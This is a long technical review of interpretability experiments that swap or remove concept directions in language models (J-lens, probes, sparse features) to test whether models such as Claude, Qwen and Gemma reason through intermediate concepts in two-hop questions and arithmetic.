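Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. To test how typical this is, Gurnee and colleagues assembled 50 two-hop prompts with known intermediates. For each intermediate, they drew a random replacement from the same category and swapped the two concepts' J-lens coordinates at every token position. A trial succeeded only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely next token.

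| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

The criterion is strict because one particular token must rank first out of the whole vocabulary. Merely damaging the original answer would almost never do this, so these rates are strong evidence for the second premise on Claude. In all three models, the same exchange succeeded substantially less often with vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens.

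A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the intermediate on that prompt, or it may use a direction that the J-lens vector only roughly matches. The 70 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude reasons through the intermediate.

### One swap from France to China, several questions

If later layers treat the vector for a country as a country, the same swap should give different answers to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They swapped France for China the same way each time, at every token position and across a band of middle layers. Claude gave China's capital, language and continent.

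These prompts name the country, so they involve only one hop. They test whether many different lookups can use the same vector, which a two-hop question with a single answer can't show.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items, which make 12 ordered pairs, and each pair was tested on four questions, for a total of 192 trials. The intended answer came first in 76 trials (40 percent). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53 percent).

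The average combines very different success rates. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps between number words in none of 48. Swaps between months and swaps between animals account for the other 34 successes, with months succeeding more often. When a swap failed, Claude usually still gave the original answer, and the intended answer often appeared further down the list of candidate answers.

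Gurnee and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how strongly the concept was present along its J-lens vector before the change. They measured this as the cosine between the unaltered activation and the vector, averaged over the positions of the named item and the answer. The cosine was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

This is unsurprising, because a swap only exchanges the amounts of the two concepts already present in the activation. If it contains 0.2 units of "seven" and none of "four", the swap changes almost nothing, even if the model represents seven in some other way.

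The reason number words have such weak J-lens coordinates is unknown. Claude may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside the J-space along directions that don't match the vectors for the corresponding words. Swaps did work on the intermediate results of a calculation, so the failure doesn't extend to all numbers.

Results from the much smaller Gemma-3-4B suggest one reason why swaps work well for countries. From layer 1 onwards, the J-lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own token. At layer 4, it ranked a word from the antonym or translation tasks only about 200th at that word's own token, and words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging across contexts, because a name has much the same effect in all of them, while a word such as "flat", with 24 listed senses, does not.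 In their one-hop tests, J-lens swaps produced the new country's capital for 73 percent of pairs, but succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on antonyms and translations. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for number words, whose meanings are fairly stable.

### How a swap could smuggle in the answer

The simplest objection is that the vectors for France and Paris lie close together, so swapping France for China would also remove part of the Paris vector and add part of the Beijing vector. If the model answered "Beijing", the swap would have worked by weakly changing the answer directly.

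Nanda considered a subtler version, in which the model skips the step of identifying the country. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general "Frenchness" with the request for a capital and get Paris, without looking up the capital of France.

A toy model shows that the first two premises can both hold in this case. Let an activation consist of four numbers, which represent Frenchness, Chineseness, "capital city" and "country". The concept vectors are then:

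- France: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- China: (0, 1, 0, 1)
- Paris: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- Beijing: (0, 1, 1, 0)

Champagne contributes Frenchness and the request contributes "capital city", so the activation is (1, 0, 1, 0). The scores are the inner products of this activation with the four vectors.

| Intervention | Activation | France | China | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
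| Swap France and China | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap Paris and Beijing | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This model contains no step that turns a country into its capital. Even so, France can be read from it before the intervention, with a higher score than China, and swapping the two countries changes the answer from Paris to Beijing. It would therefore be false to conclude from these results that the model uses the country to compute its answer.

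The France-to-China experiment can't rule this out. Chineseness plus "capital city" gives Beijing, and Chineseness plus "language" gives Chinese, so one swap would still redirect several answers. The toy model does predict that swapping the countries and swapping the capitals will be equally effective at every layer, because both make exactly the same change.

### The intermediate takes effect before the answer

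In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the other when Gurnee and colleagues applied both over different ranges of layers. The median difference was about 17 percent of the model's depth, which would be about 11 layers in a 64-layer model.

In a stretch of layers, then, changing the country works better than changing the capital. If the country swap worked only through an overlap with the capital, it should have been weaker there. The later layers must therefore be using the country, probably to look up its capital. This is the best evidence for the third premise, and Nanda, too, considers the "Frenchness" explanation unlikely for Claude.

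The comparison includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, and a median is weak evidence about any one prompt, so Claude may still take shortcuts on some questions. The J-lens might also capture countries accurately at an earlier depth than capitals, which would delay the answer swap even in a model that never looks up a capital.

An experiment on arithmetic avoids this second problem because it doesn't use the J-lens. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", where the steps are 21, 42 and 49. To replace 21 with another value, the researchers averaged activations over many prompts where the first sum had that value, subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer only at around 71 percent of the model's depth. Replacing 42 worked at around 79 percent, and replacing 49 worked only in the last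 few layers. The J-lens readouts had shown each of the three numbers at the same depth where replacing it worked.

### The same number in two places

Another test on the same calculation, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, bears even more directly on smuggled answers. The researchers swapped the number 63 into two different steps:

| Number replaced by 63 | Remaining calculation | Favoured answer |
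|---|---|---|
| 42 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |

In both cases, the implied answer rose from negligible probability to the top rank. If the vector for 63 had contained an answer, it would have favoured the same answer both times.

A general direction for numerical size, comparable to "Frenchness", doesn't explain the results either. Replacing 42 with 63 adds 21, and adding 21 to the original answer of 49 does give 70. But replacing 21 with 63 adds 42, which would give 91 instead of 133. To reach 133, the later layers have to double the new number.

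The J-lens had shown the word "doubled" on the way to 42, and swapping it for "tripled" made Claude answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the operands 4 and 17 for other numbers had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. These results come from one calculation, but they show Claude using three intermediates in the way the argument requires.

A decision task without numbers gives a similar result. The prompt gave Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, described the latest outcome as having made Claude happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat or switch. With "happy", the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and Claude chose A; with "sad", it showed words such as "switch" and Claude chose B. Swapping these words' vectors between the two prompts reversed both choices. A vector for "switch" can hardly contain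 the letter B, because switching means B only when the previous choice was A.

### Splitting the concept in two

The swaps above mostly use J-lens vectors, which measure a tendency to say a word. Such a vector might push the answer in the right direction without being the model's real representation of the intermediate. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second vector for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates.

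They split this vector, called a probe, into a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. They then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop prompts, using each part separately.

| Vectors used in the swap | Intended answer came first |
|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
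| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The smaller part of the probe did as well as the plain J-lens vectors, and the larger part did less than half as well. The larger part's effect also depended mostly on later layers writing the concept back along the J-lens directions, as in the experiment on naming a sport. When the researchers blocked this, the success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent.

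These results make it unlikely that the J-lens vectors work by accident, since a vector built another way works through the same few directions. They are weaker evidence against the smuggled-answer objection than the timing and the arithmetic are. Averaging over prompts with different questions should dilute any single answer in the probe, so that "Beijing" counts only in proportion to the prompts that ask for a capital. But the J-lens part can include words associated with the country as well as its name, and averaging would not remove general associations with China.

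### Two hops in models of 6 and 8 billion parameters

Mid-size models often know both facts behind a two-hop question and still can't combine them. Liu and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. Llama 3 8B answered 609 of the two-hop questions correctly, along with the single facts they depend on. On another 420, it knew the single facts but got the two-hop question wrong. Swapping the intermediate on one of those 420 would test little, because the model already fails to complete the second hop.

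For the questions that the model answered, Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in the model's description of an activation. The table gives the average layers for Llama 3 8B, with the first intermediate read at the subject of the question and the answer at the last token.

| Questions | First intermediate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
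| Four hops | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the intermediate was readable before the answer, as one would expect if the model went through the intermediate. On four-hop questions, the answer was readable before the first intermediate. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models recall many related facts in parallel and select among them later, rather than working through the hops in sequence. The averages for GPT-J-6B, an older open model, don't show this reversal: on four-hop questions, the first intermediate appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

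The order in which the intermediate and the answer become readable is less clear at the last token alone. Llama's answer became readable there at layer 10.1 on average, and the intermediate at layer 11.8. Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, so small differences between these averages mean little. These results don't show which entities the model used.

### Swaps on mid-size models

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* shows that swapping phrases can redirect answers in open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. But its trials didn't compare the intermediate with the answer layer by layer, so we can't tell from them whether the model used the changed intermediate to look up the new answer or the swap inserted that answer directly.

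Nanda made that comparison on Qwen3.6-27B, and the result was less favourable than on Claude. On some prompts (Nanda didn't say how many), swapping the intermediate was about as effective as swapping the answer. The toy model predicts this for a network that combines Frenchness with "capital city", but it doesn't prove that Qwen works this way, since two different processes can have effects of similar size. Still, the result means that we can't infer from Claude that the third premise holds for a mid-size model, and the comparison has to be made for each prompt.

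*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reran Anthropic's intermediate-swap and France-to-China tasks on several open models. Its score averages over interventions at each layer, and an edit would score 100 if it brought the new word into the top ten and pushed the old one out at every layer. The table shows the scores for the intermediate-swap task.

| Model | J-lens swap | Gradient edit |
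|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B | 14.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 15.8 | 40.8 |

On the France-to-China task, the J-lens swap scored only 1.9 to 4.1 on these models, and the gradient edit scored 3.4 to 31.4. These scores aren't comparable to the 70 percent on Claude, because they include layers too early or too late for any swap to work. They also come from changing one layer at a time, whereas the Claude experiments changed a band of layers together.

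The gradient edit cuts the chosen position off from the earlier text, runs the remaining layers, and calculates which change to the activation would most increase the score of a chosen word as the next token. It sizes the change so that, by a linear estimate, the word would reach a probability of 99 percent. Because the edit targets the output directly, it can succeed by making a word a more likely output, without any lookup in between. Its higher scores therefore show that these models are easier to redirect than the J-lens swap suggests, but not that they compute through the intermediate.

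### France, China and a control with Germany

*JLence*, a small reproduction, repeated the France-to-China experiment on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It first took readouts on a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle layers and reached similar ranks only around layer 22. In Gemma-2-9B, "Paris" was at the top of the J-lens readout by layer 25, six layers earlier than in the logit lens readout, with "France" just below it.

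These readouts show that the J-lens finds relevant words earlier, but they give little evidence of how the model reaches its answer. "Paris" and "France" appeared side by side in Gemma-2-9B, so neither clearly came first. The question is also flawed because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model could answer correctly just by naming the city it associates with the tower. Asking about a landmark outside its country's capital, such as the Sydney Opera House, would avoid this problem.

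Exchanging France for China in a band of middle layers changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The reproduction also applied the same swap to a question about Germany as a control. If the swap affects only France, the model should still answer "Berlin".

| Model | Effect on a question about France | Effect on the capital of Germany |
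|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Continent: Europe 70% → Asia 70% | Berlin fell from 48% to 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Continent: Europe 88% → Asia 90% | Beijing stayed at about 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Capital: Paris 45% → Beijing 42% | Berlin 58% → Beijing 72% |

The control failed in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and held in the 7-billion-parameter one. It failed again in the larger Gemma-2-9B, where the swap made "Beijing" even more likely for Germany than for France. How far apart a model keeps countries may depend more on its family than its size, but three models are too few to tell.

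The likely cause is overlap between the vectors of European countries. If so, an activation that represents Germany also contains some of the France vector, and the swap replaces that portion with the China vector. *JLence* describes the Gemma edit as actually going from "European country" to China. The edit still affects the French questions, but the effect can't be attributed to France in particular. A comparable control for the sushi question would apply the Japan-to-France swap to a question about Korea.

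### From China to Nigeria with sparse features

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders rather than a lens to change the country represented in a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break an activation down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B.

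To find the features that belong to a country, they took the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text. This left around 70 groups of linked features per prompt, only two or three of which had a large effect on the answer. The group for China was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency.

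The researchers then switched off the China group and amplified the one for Nigeria. The model now gave "Abuja" as China's capital with a probability of 87 percent. It gave "Naira" as the currency and "English" as the main language. Across ten target countries, with 27 prompts for each, such swaps produced the intended answer 96 percent of the time. They worked every time for eight countries and in 78 percent of cases for Poland and Spain.

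The relation between country and answer could also be changed. When the researchers replaced the "capital" group with one for "language", the model answered a question about China's capital with "Mandarin". Replacing both groups, China with Nigeria and capital with language, produced "English". When the researchers switched off only the China group, the model gave other capitals, with "Madrid" first at 39 percent. The request for a capital therefore seems to remain when the country is removed, as it would if the model represented the two separately.

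Every prompt named the country, so the 96 percent doesn't measure two-hop reasoning. Most country groups also began in the first layer, so swapping them comes close to changing the word in the prompt. The separate groups are about as consistent with the "Frenchness" account as with a lookup, since both involve one representation for the country and another for what the question asks. The study does show, with a method unrelated to the J-lens, that the model can use one set of country features to answer several different questions.

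### Dallas, Texas and Austin in a small open model

Zahedi and colleagues ran the most detailed open-model test of the Dallas question on Gemma-3-4B, which is below the mid-size range. They used 46 American cities, with the state as the intermediate, and 51 cities elsewhere, with the country as the intermediate. Gemma answered 25 of the American questions and 30 of the others correctly. Most of its wrong answers were the intermediate itself, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

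They changed a single activation, at the token "Dallas" in layer 21, by removing the Texas component and adding four times that amount along the California direction. The model then answered "Sacramento". Across the American questions, such edits produced the new state's capital for 92 percent of 40 pairs. On the questions about other countries, edits worked best at layer 18, where 98 percent succeeded. Random changes never succeeded.

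| Change at the city token | American questions | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| State or country, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| City itself, J-lens directions | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |

Changing the state worked better than changing Dallas to Oakland, which suggests that the later computation relies more on the state stored at that token than on the city's name. Changing the state also worked nearly as often as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other city.

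In the readouts at the last token, the state appeared before the capital in 92 percent of the American questions, at median layers of 23 and 27 out of 34. For other countries, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77 percent of cases, as would be expected if the model had memorised a direct link from a city to its country's capital. Yet the country swap succeeded 98 percent of the time on these questions. We can't tell from the high success rate alone whether the readout misses an earlier step or the swap can redirect the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally take.

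The same swap worked far less often at the last token. Texas is readable there from layer 23, but replacing it gave the new capital in at most 8 percent of the American pairs and 22 percent of the others. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California". If the California vector had contained much of Sacramento, adding it where the model gives its answer should have favoured "Sacramento". This is evidence against the explanation that the swapped vector already contains the answer, at least in the American questions. Copying the whole activation at the last token did change the answer from layer 25 onwards, so the information that determined the capital was present there by then. Swapping only the direction labelled "Texas" was usually not enough to produce the new capital.

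## Present, sufficient or necessary: when a readable concept is not what the answer rests on

The swaps on the Dallas question don't show whether Gemma needs the concept of Texas to answer "Austin". To test that, an experimenter has to remove the concept without replacing it with another state.

### What each test establishes

We can compare the sushi question with a version that gives no clue to the country, such as "The capital of the country where it originated is". Let h be an activation in the sushi run, g the activation at the same layer and position in the comparison run, and P the projection onto the directions that represent Japan. Then Ph is the Japan component of h, and (I − P)h is the rest of h.

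- Japan is present if a readout can recover it from h.
- The Japan component is sufficient if the comparison run answers "Tokyo" after an experimenter replaces g with (I − P)g + Ph.
- The Japan component is necessary if the sushi run stops answering "Tokyo" after an experimenter replaces h with (I − P)h + Pg.

The definitions of sufficiency and necessity come from *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026), which studies how a model gets from a flag to a capital. Both depend on the chosen directions, layers and comparison run. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses the terms similarly and warns that they don't mean logical sufficiency or necessity. It also calls for specificity, meaning that matched random changes should not have the same effect.

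A toy model shows how one of these relations can hold without another. It answers "Tokyo" whenever the support for that answer, summed over the Japan component and everything else, is at least 1.

| Support from Japan | Support from the rest | Japan component alone | Everything except Japan | The Japan component is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Tokyo | Wrong answer | Sufficient and necessary |
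| 2 | 2 | Tokyo | Tokyo | Sufficient only |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Necessary only |
| 0 | 2 | Wrong answer | Tokyo | Neither |

"Japan" could top the readout in all four rows, including the last, where it has no influence on the answer.

A successful injection is evidence of sufficiency only. In the row where both sources give 2 units of support each, if the best-supported answer wins, replacing Japan with enough France to give "Paris" 3 units makes the model answer "Paris", by 3 to 2. But if the experimenter had only removed Japan, the model would still have answered "Tokyo". Experimenters also often inject more of a concept than the model normally holds, as in the Dallas edits.

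### A Spanish passage and a line of 46 characters

The clearest cases of a concept that is present but unnecessary come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question:

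| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. If Claude had relied on the swapped label, it should have treated the whole passage as French and answered "No". Across the eight passages, the answers about the language followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the continuations and the detection of the foreign sentence hardly changed. The language's name was readable at similar rates in every condition, so no one could have used the readout to tell which tasks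 depended on it.

The swap didn't change the activations at the passage's own tokens, so Claude could still use them to continue in Spanish. The experiment therefore shows that Claude doesn't need the label "Spanish" at the question to continue the passage, but it may need the same direction within the passage.

The separation looks different in Qwen3.6-27B. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated many of the Claude experiments on three open models. In Qwen, the readout did distinguish tasks that called for the language from tasks that didn't: the difference in how often the language was readable was 1.00, the largest possible.

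Gurnee and colleagues also found the reverse, where Claude uses information that the lens doesn't show. They had Claude continue eleven passages with regular line breaks, which requires keeping track of line length. Claude broke its lines at about the right column, but number words and two-digit numbers were essentially absent from the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter of the count, Claude answered "F", for forty-six, and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never wrote a number.

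The researchers then swapped every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. The reported length changed from 46 to 65 (an exact swap would have given 66), and the first letter changed from "F" to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. This last result is weak evidence by itself, because there was almost nothing to swap there. Together with the blank readout, it suggests that Claude stores the count for line breaks in some other form and converts it to answer questions about the number.

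The results for grammar were similar. Claude continued one passage with the adjective "unacceptable", but "adjective" was absent from the readout. The label appeared when Claude was asked for the part of speech of the next word.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* proposes that the J-lens shows content that is influencing the next token and misses content the model is only holding. The Claude results contradict both claims, since "Spanish" was readable when the continuation didn't depend on it, and the line length was unreadable while Claude was using it. The J-lens averages over many texts, so it can only show what a direction usually does, not whether the model is using it now.

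### Removing the strongest directions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested necessity without choosing a concept in advance. At each position, over a band of layers, they projected out the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in an unaltered run, so that Claude could still produce its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of this removal covered different ranges of layers.

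Heavy removal cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to almost zero. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammaticality or extracting answers from a text. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced results it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

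Gurnee and colleagues draw the line between automatic tasks and tasks that require flexible reasoning. Performance on free-form trivia questions fell sharply, which fits this poorly because many of them ask for a single fact, as many multiple-choice exam questions do. It may also matter whether the model has to produce the answer or only pick it from a list. The researchers say they can't predict which tasks will need the lens directions.

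The collapse on two-hop questions doesn't show that Claude needs the intermediate concept specifically. For the sushi question, the ten vectors might include "food", "country" and "capital" as well as "Japan", and losing any of these could be enough to make Claude fail. The R-lens developers ran a more specific test on open models. They removed only the direction for the intermediate concept, and accuracy still fell.

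The necessary layers can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude needed a concept's J-lens vector in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but only in late layers to name it.

The effects were much milder in Qwen3.6-27B, on one-hop prompts such as "the capital of France is". The table shows the share of correct answers that stayed correct after each removal, as reported in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*.

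| Directions removed from Qwen3.6-27B | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 100% |
| The concept named in the question, such as France | 72% |
| The answer, such as Paris | 53% |
| Ten that best reconstruct the activation | 64% |
| Ten for random tokens | 97% |

The controls show that the losses come from removing these particular directions. Still, nearly three quarters of the answers stayed correct without the direction for the concept they were about. In the same model, swapping that concept for another produced the intended new answer in 42 percent of 192 trials. The removal test included only questions that Qwen had answered correctly, so the two percentages cover different sets of trials, but both interventions left many answers unaffected.

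### Fifty flags

Huang and Wang's November 2026 study measures sufficiency and necessity on the same questions. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images, 50 flags from an emoji set and asked for either the country or its capital. The capital question has the same structure as the sushi question. For example, a picture of a flag leads to Canada, which leads to Ottawa, but the text doesn't mention Canada.

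In one example, after the J-lens coordinates for the tokens "Canada" and "Australia" were swapped, the model was asked about the Canadian flag. It named the country as Australia but still gave the capital as Ottawa. If the model had been asked only for the country, the swap would have seemed completely successful.

They then represented each country by 25 directions. To choose them for Canada, they subtracted the average activation for other countries from the activation for Canada, then added J-lens vectors one at a time to reconstruct the difference. The set included "Canada" and "Canadian", but also "maple", which ranked 116th in the readout and had the third-largest weight in the reconstruction. An edit using such sets changed the capital the model gave to "Canberra".

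The edit with 25 directions also used a different operation. Instead of exchanging two amounts within the Canadian run, it copied a whole component from a run on the Australian flag:

h′ = (I − P)h(Canada) + P · h(Australia)

Here P projects onto the directions for both countries. To separate the two changes, Huang and Wang also kept this operation fixed and varied only the directions. The edit redirected nearly every capital answer with five directions per country, chosen by reconstruction, but fewer than half with about eight directions for different forms of the country's name. The choice of directions therefore matters more than their number, and the name directions capture only part of what the model uses to find the capital.

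The copied component may contain more than the country. In the Australian run, the model also had to answer the capital question, so its late layers already represented "Canberra". The main edits covered every layer of the language model, including these. Huang and Wang excluded tokens from the capitals' names when choosing directions, but related directions could still carry part of the answer.

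Huang and Wang also edited windows of three, five or nine layers. Wider windows worked better on the capital question even when all of them ended at the same late layer, so the earlier edits must have contributed something. This makes it less likely that the edit works only by inserting the answer at the end. A cleaner test would copy the component from a run that asks only which country the flag belongs to, since answering that question doesn't require computing "Canberra".

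For the necessity and sufficiency tests, the comparison run showed the model a plain grey image with the same capital question. Huang and Wang kept only cases that the model answered correctly with the flag and incorrectly with the grey image. They scored each case as

N = Y(flag) · [1 − Y(flag, country component from grey run)]

S = [1 − Y(grey)] · Y(grey, country component from flag run)

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 35 directions per country, transferring the country component to the grey run restored about 85 percent of the capital answers. But the component was both sufficient and necessary in only about 15 percent of cases. So in roughly 70 percent, it was enough to produce the capital, but the model still gave the right capital without it. These cases match the row of the toy table where each source of support is enough by itself.

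The name directions rarely restored a capital, and removing them almost never disrupted one. Directions for the capital were necessary more often than directions for the country, as expected of a component closer to the output.

Huang and Wang repeated the tests with 25 directions on nine models from three families: Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. In every family, the country component was necessary less often in larger models. It was sufficient more often in larger Gemma and DeepSeek models, but less often in larger Qwen models. The drop in necessity may occur because larger models have more ways of reaching a capital, or because the same 25 directions cover a smaller part of what a larger model represents about a country.

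### Calling codes and airport codes

A component that produces the right capital may not produce other facts about the country. Huang and Wang tested 51 pairs of countries with seven questions about the name, capital, continent, currency code, three-letter country code, internet domain and telephone calling code. When they used 25 directions to change Ireland to Tunisia, the capital changed from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and the currency code from "EUR" to "TND", but the edit didn't produce Tunisia's internet domain or calling code. Across all pairs, calling codes were still less reliable than the other answers even with the largest set of directions.

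Copying the entire activation produced the intended answer to every question, so the missing information was somewhere in the activation. But this is a weak control, because copying the full activation at every layer presumably copies the finished answer too.

Edits failed in other ways on longer chains. When asked for the code of the international airport serving the capital of the country shown, the model answered "CPH" for Denmark. After an edit from Denmark to Jamaica, it answered "SIN", the code for Singapore, instead of "KIN" for Kingston. In 40 cases with longer chains, changing the directions for both the country and its capital produced the intended answer more often than changing only the country's directions.

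The necessity score N counts any wrong answer as a sign that the answer depends on the concept, even if the removal broke the lookup instead. In the airport example, N would count "SIN" the same way as an answer that changed because the model no longer had the country. The 15 percent may therefore be too high, although imperfect directions could make it too low.

### Why an answer survives the removal of its concept

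The model may have another route to the fact, such as a direct association between sushi and Tokyo, which removing Japan would leave intact.

Part of the concept may also lie outside the removed directions. Huang and Wang's results suggest this, because they needed directions such as "maple" to capture what the country's name missed. They also describe an experiment by Kawada and Kellis, who split activations in Llama and Qwen models into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Exchanging the J-lens parts between runs didn't change how often the models accepted a supplied answer, but exchanging the remainders did. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that, in small puzzle-solving networks, removing directions found by probes had no more effect than random removals, while replacing whole states had a much larger effect.

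Later layers might also restore a concept after it is removed, since the two-hop swaps on Claude showed that these layers can write a concept back along the J-lens directions.

The most direct evidence of repair comes from Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that removing the direction for the concept in the question during the second loop only left all 42 correct answers correct, while removing it during loops two to four left 71 percent correct. Swaps were also less effective when limited to the second loop, succeeding in 21 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent when applied through the last three loops. In the failed second-loop swaps, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned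 to first place.

Repair mostly failed when the researchers removed ten directions instead of one during the second loop, and only 6 of the 42 answers survived. Ouro may also be unusually good at repair, because its training requires a usable prediction at the end of every loop, while an ordinary model's training doesn't require one from its middle layers.

An edit can also come too late to change the answer. Swaps in Ouro's fourth loop succeeded in only 25 percent of trials, although no later loop could undo them. By then, the original answer already ranked first. This might also explain why replacing Texas at the last token of the Dallas question had so little effect.

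These explanations predict different results if an experimenter removes Japan and then searches for it with an independent probe:

| Explanation | Is Japan still detectable after the removal? | What should make "Tokyo" disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Another route | No | Blocking both routes at once |
| Copies outside the chosen directions | Yes, at the same layer | Removing more directions, or covering more positions |
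| Repair by later layers | Not at first, but again at later layers | Repeating the removal at every later layer |

The probe could predict Japan from the word "sushi". Training it on other foods and testing it on sushi would reduce this risk.

Simple repair, in which later layers restore the country after an edit, probably doesn't explain the flag results. Huang and Wang edited every layer in turn, so whenever one layer rewrote the country along the chosen directions, the next edit replaced it. The model may instead have reached the answer by another route or used a copy of the country held elsewhere, but their study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

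If an edit has no effect, the researcher has to show that it could have had one. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers steered a model's layer-20 activations towards a different answer. As a check, they applied the same steering at the position where the model gives its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers, so they treated the steering results as uninterpretable rather than as evidence that the model ignored the information.

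Even a well-executed removal can miss a concept that the model uses, if a backup takes over as soon as the concept is gone. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a test for this case. They trained a small language model in which one module knows who holds each object, another knows where each person is, and the two communicate only through a shared channel. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu ask where the football is, but replace the message between the modules with one from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer depends on what the receiving module does with the message:

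- If it ignores the message, the answer is "room".
- If it passes on an answer contained in the message, the answer is "kitchen".
- If it takes "Bill" from the message and looks up where Bill is, the answer is "hospital".

With the replacement, the model gave the answer that required its own lookup in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without it. He and Wu then trained two models that had a second connection between the modules. These models still used the shared channel, although they could mostly do without it. They lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when it was switched off, but replacing a message in it changed 76 and 134 answers to the one that required a lookup. Random noise of matched size changed only 3 and 2.

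The test also worked on an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to produce a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Replacing the name's representation increased the answers that combined the new name with the model's own table from 12 to 71 out of 128.

A similar test for the sushi question would replace the activation at "sushi" with the activation at "pizza" from "The currency of the country where pizza originated is". An answer of "Tokyo" would mean that the copied activation had no decisive effect, and "euro" would mean that it already contained the answer to the currency question. "Rome" would mean that the model had taken Italy from the copied activation and looked up its capital, even if it also had another way to answer.

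## Where steering fails

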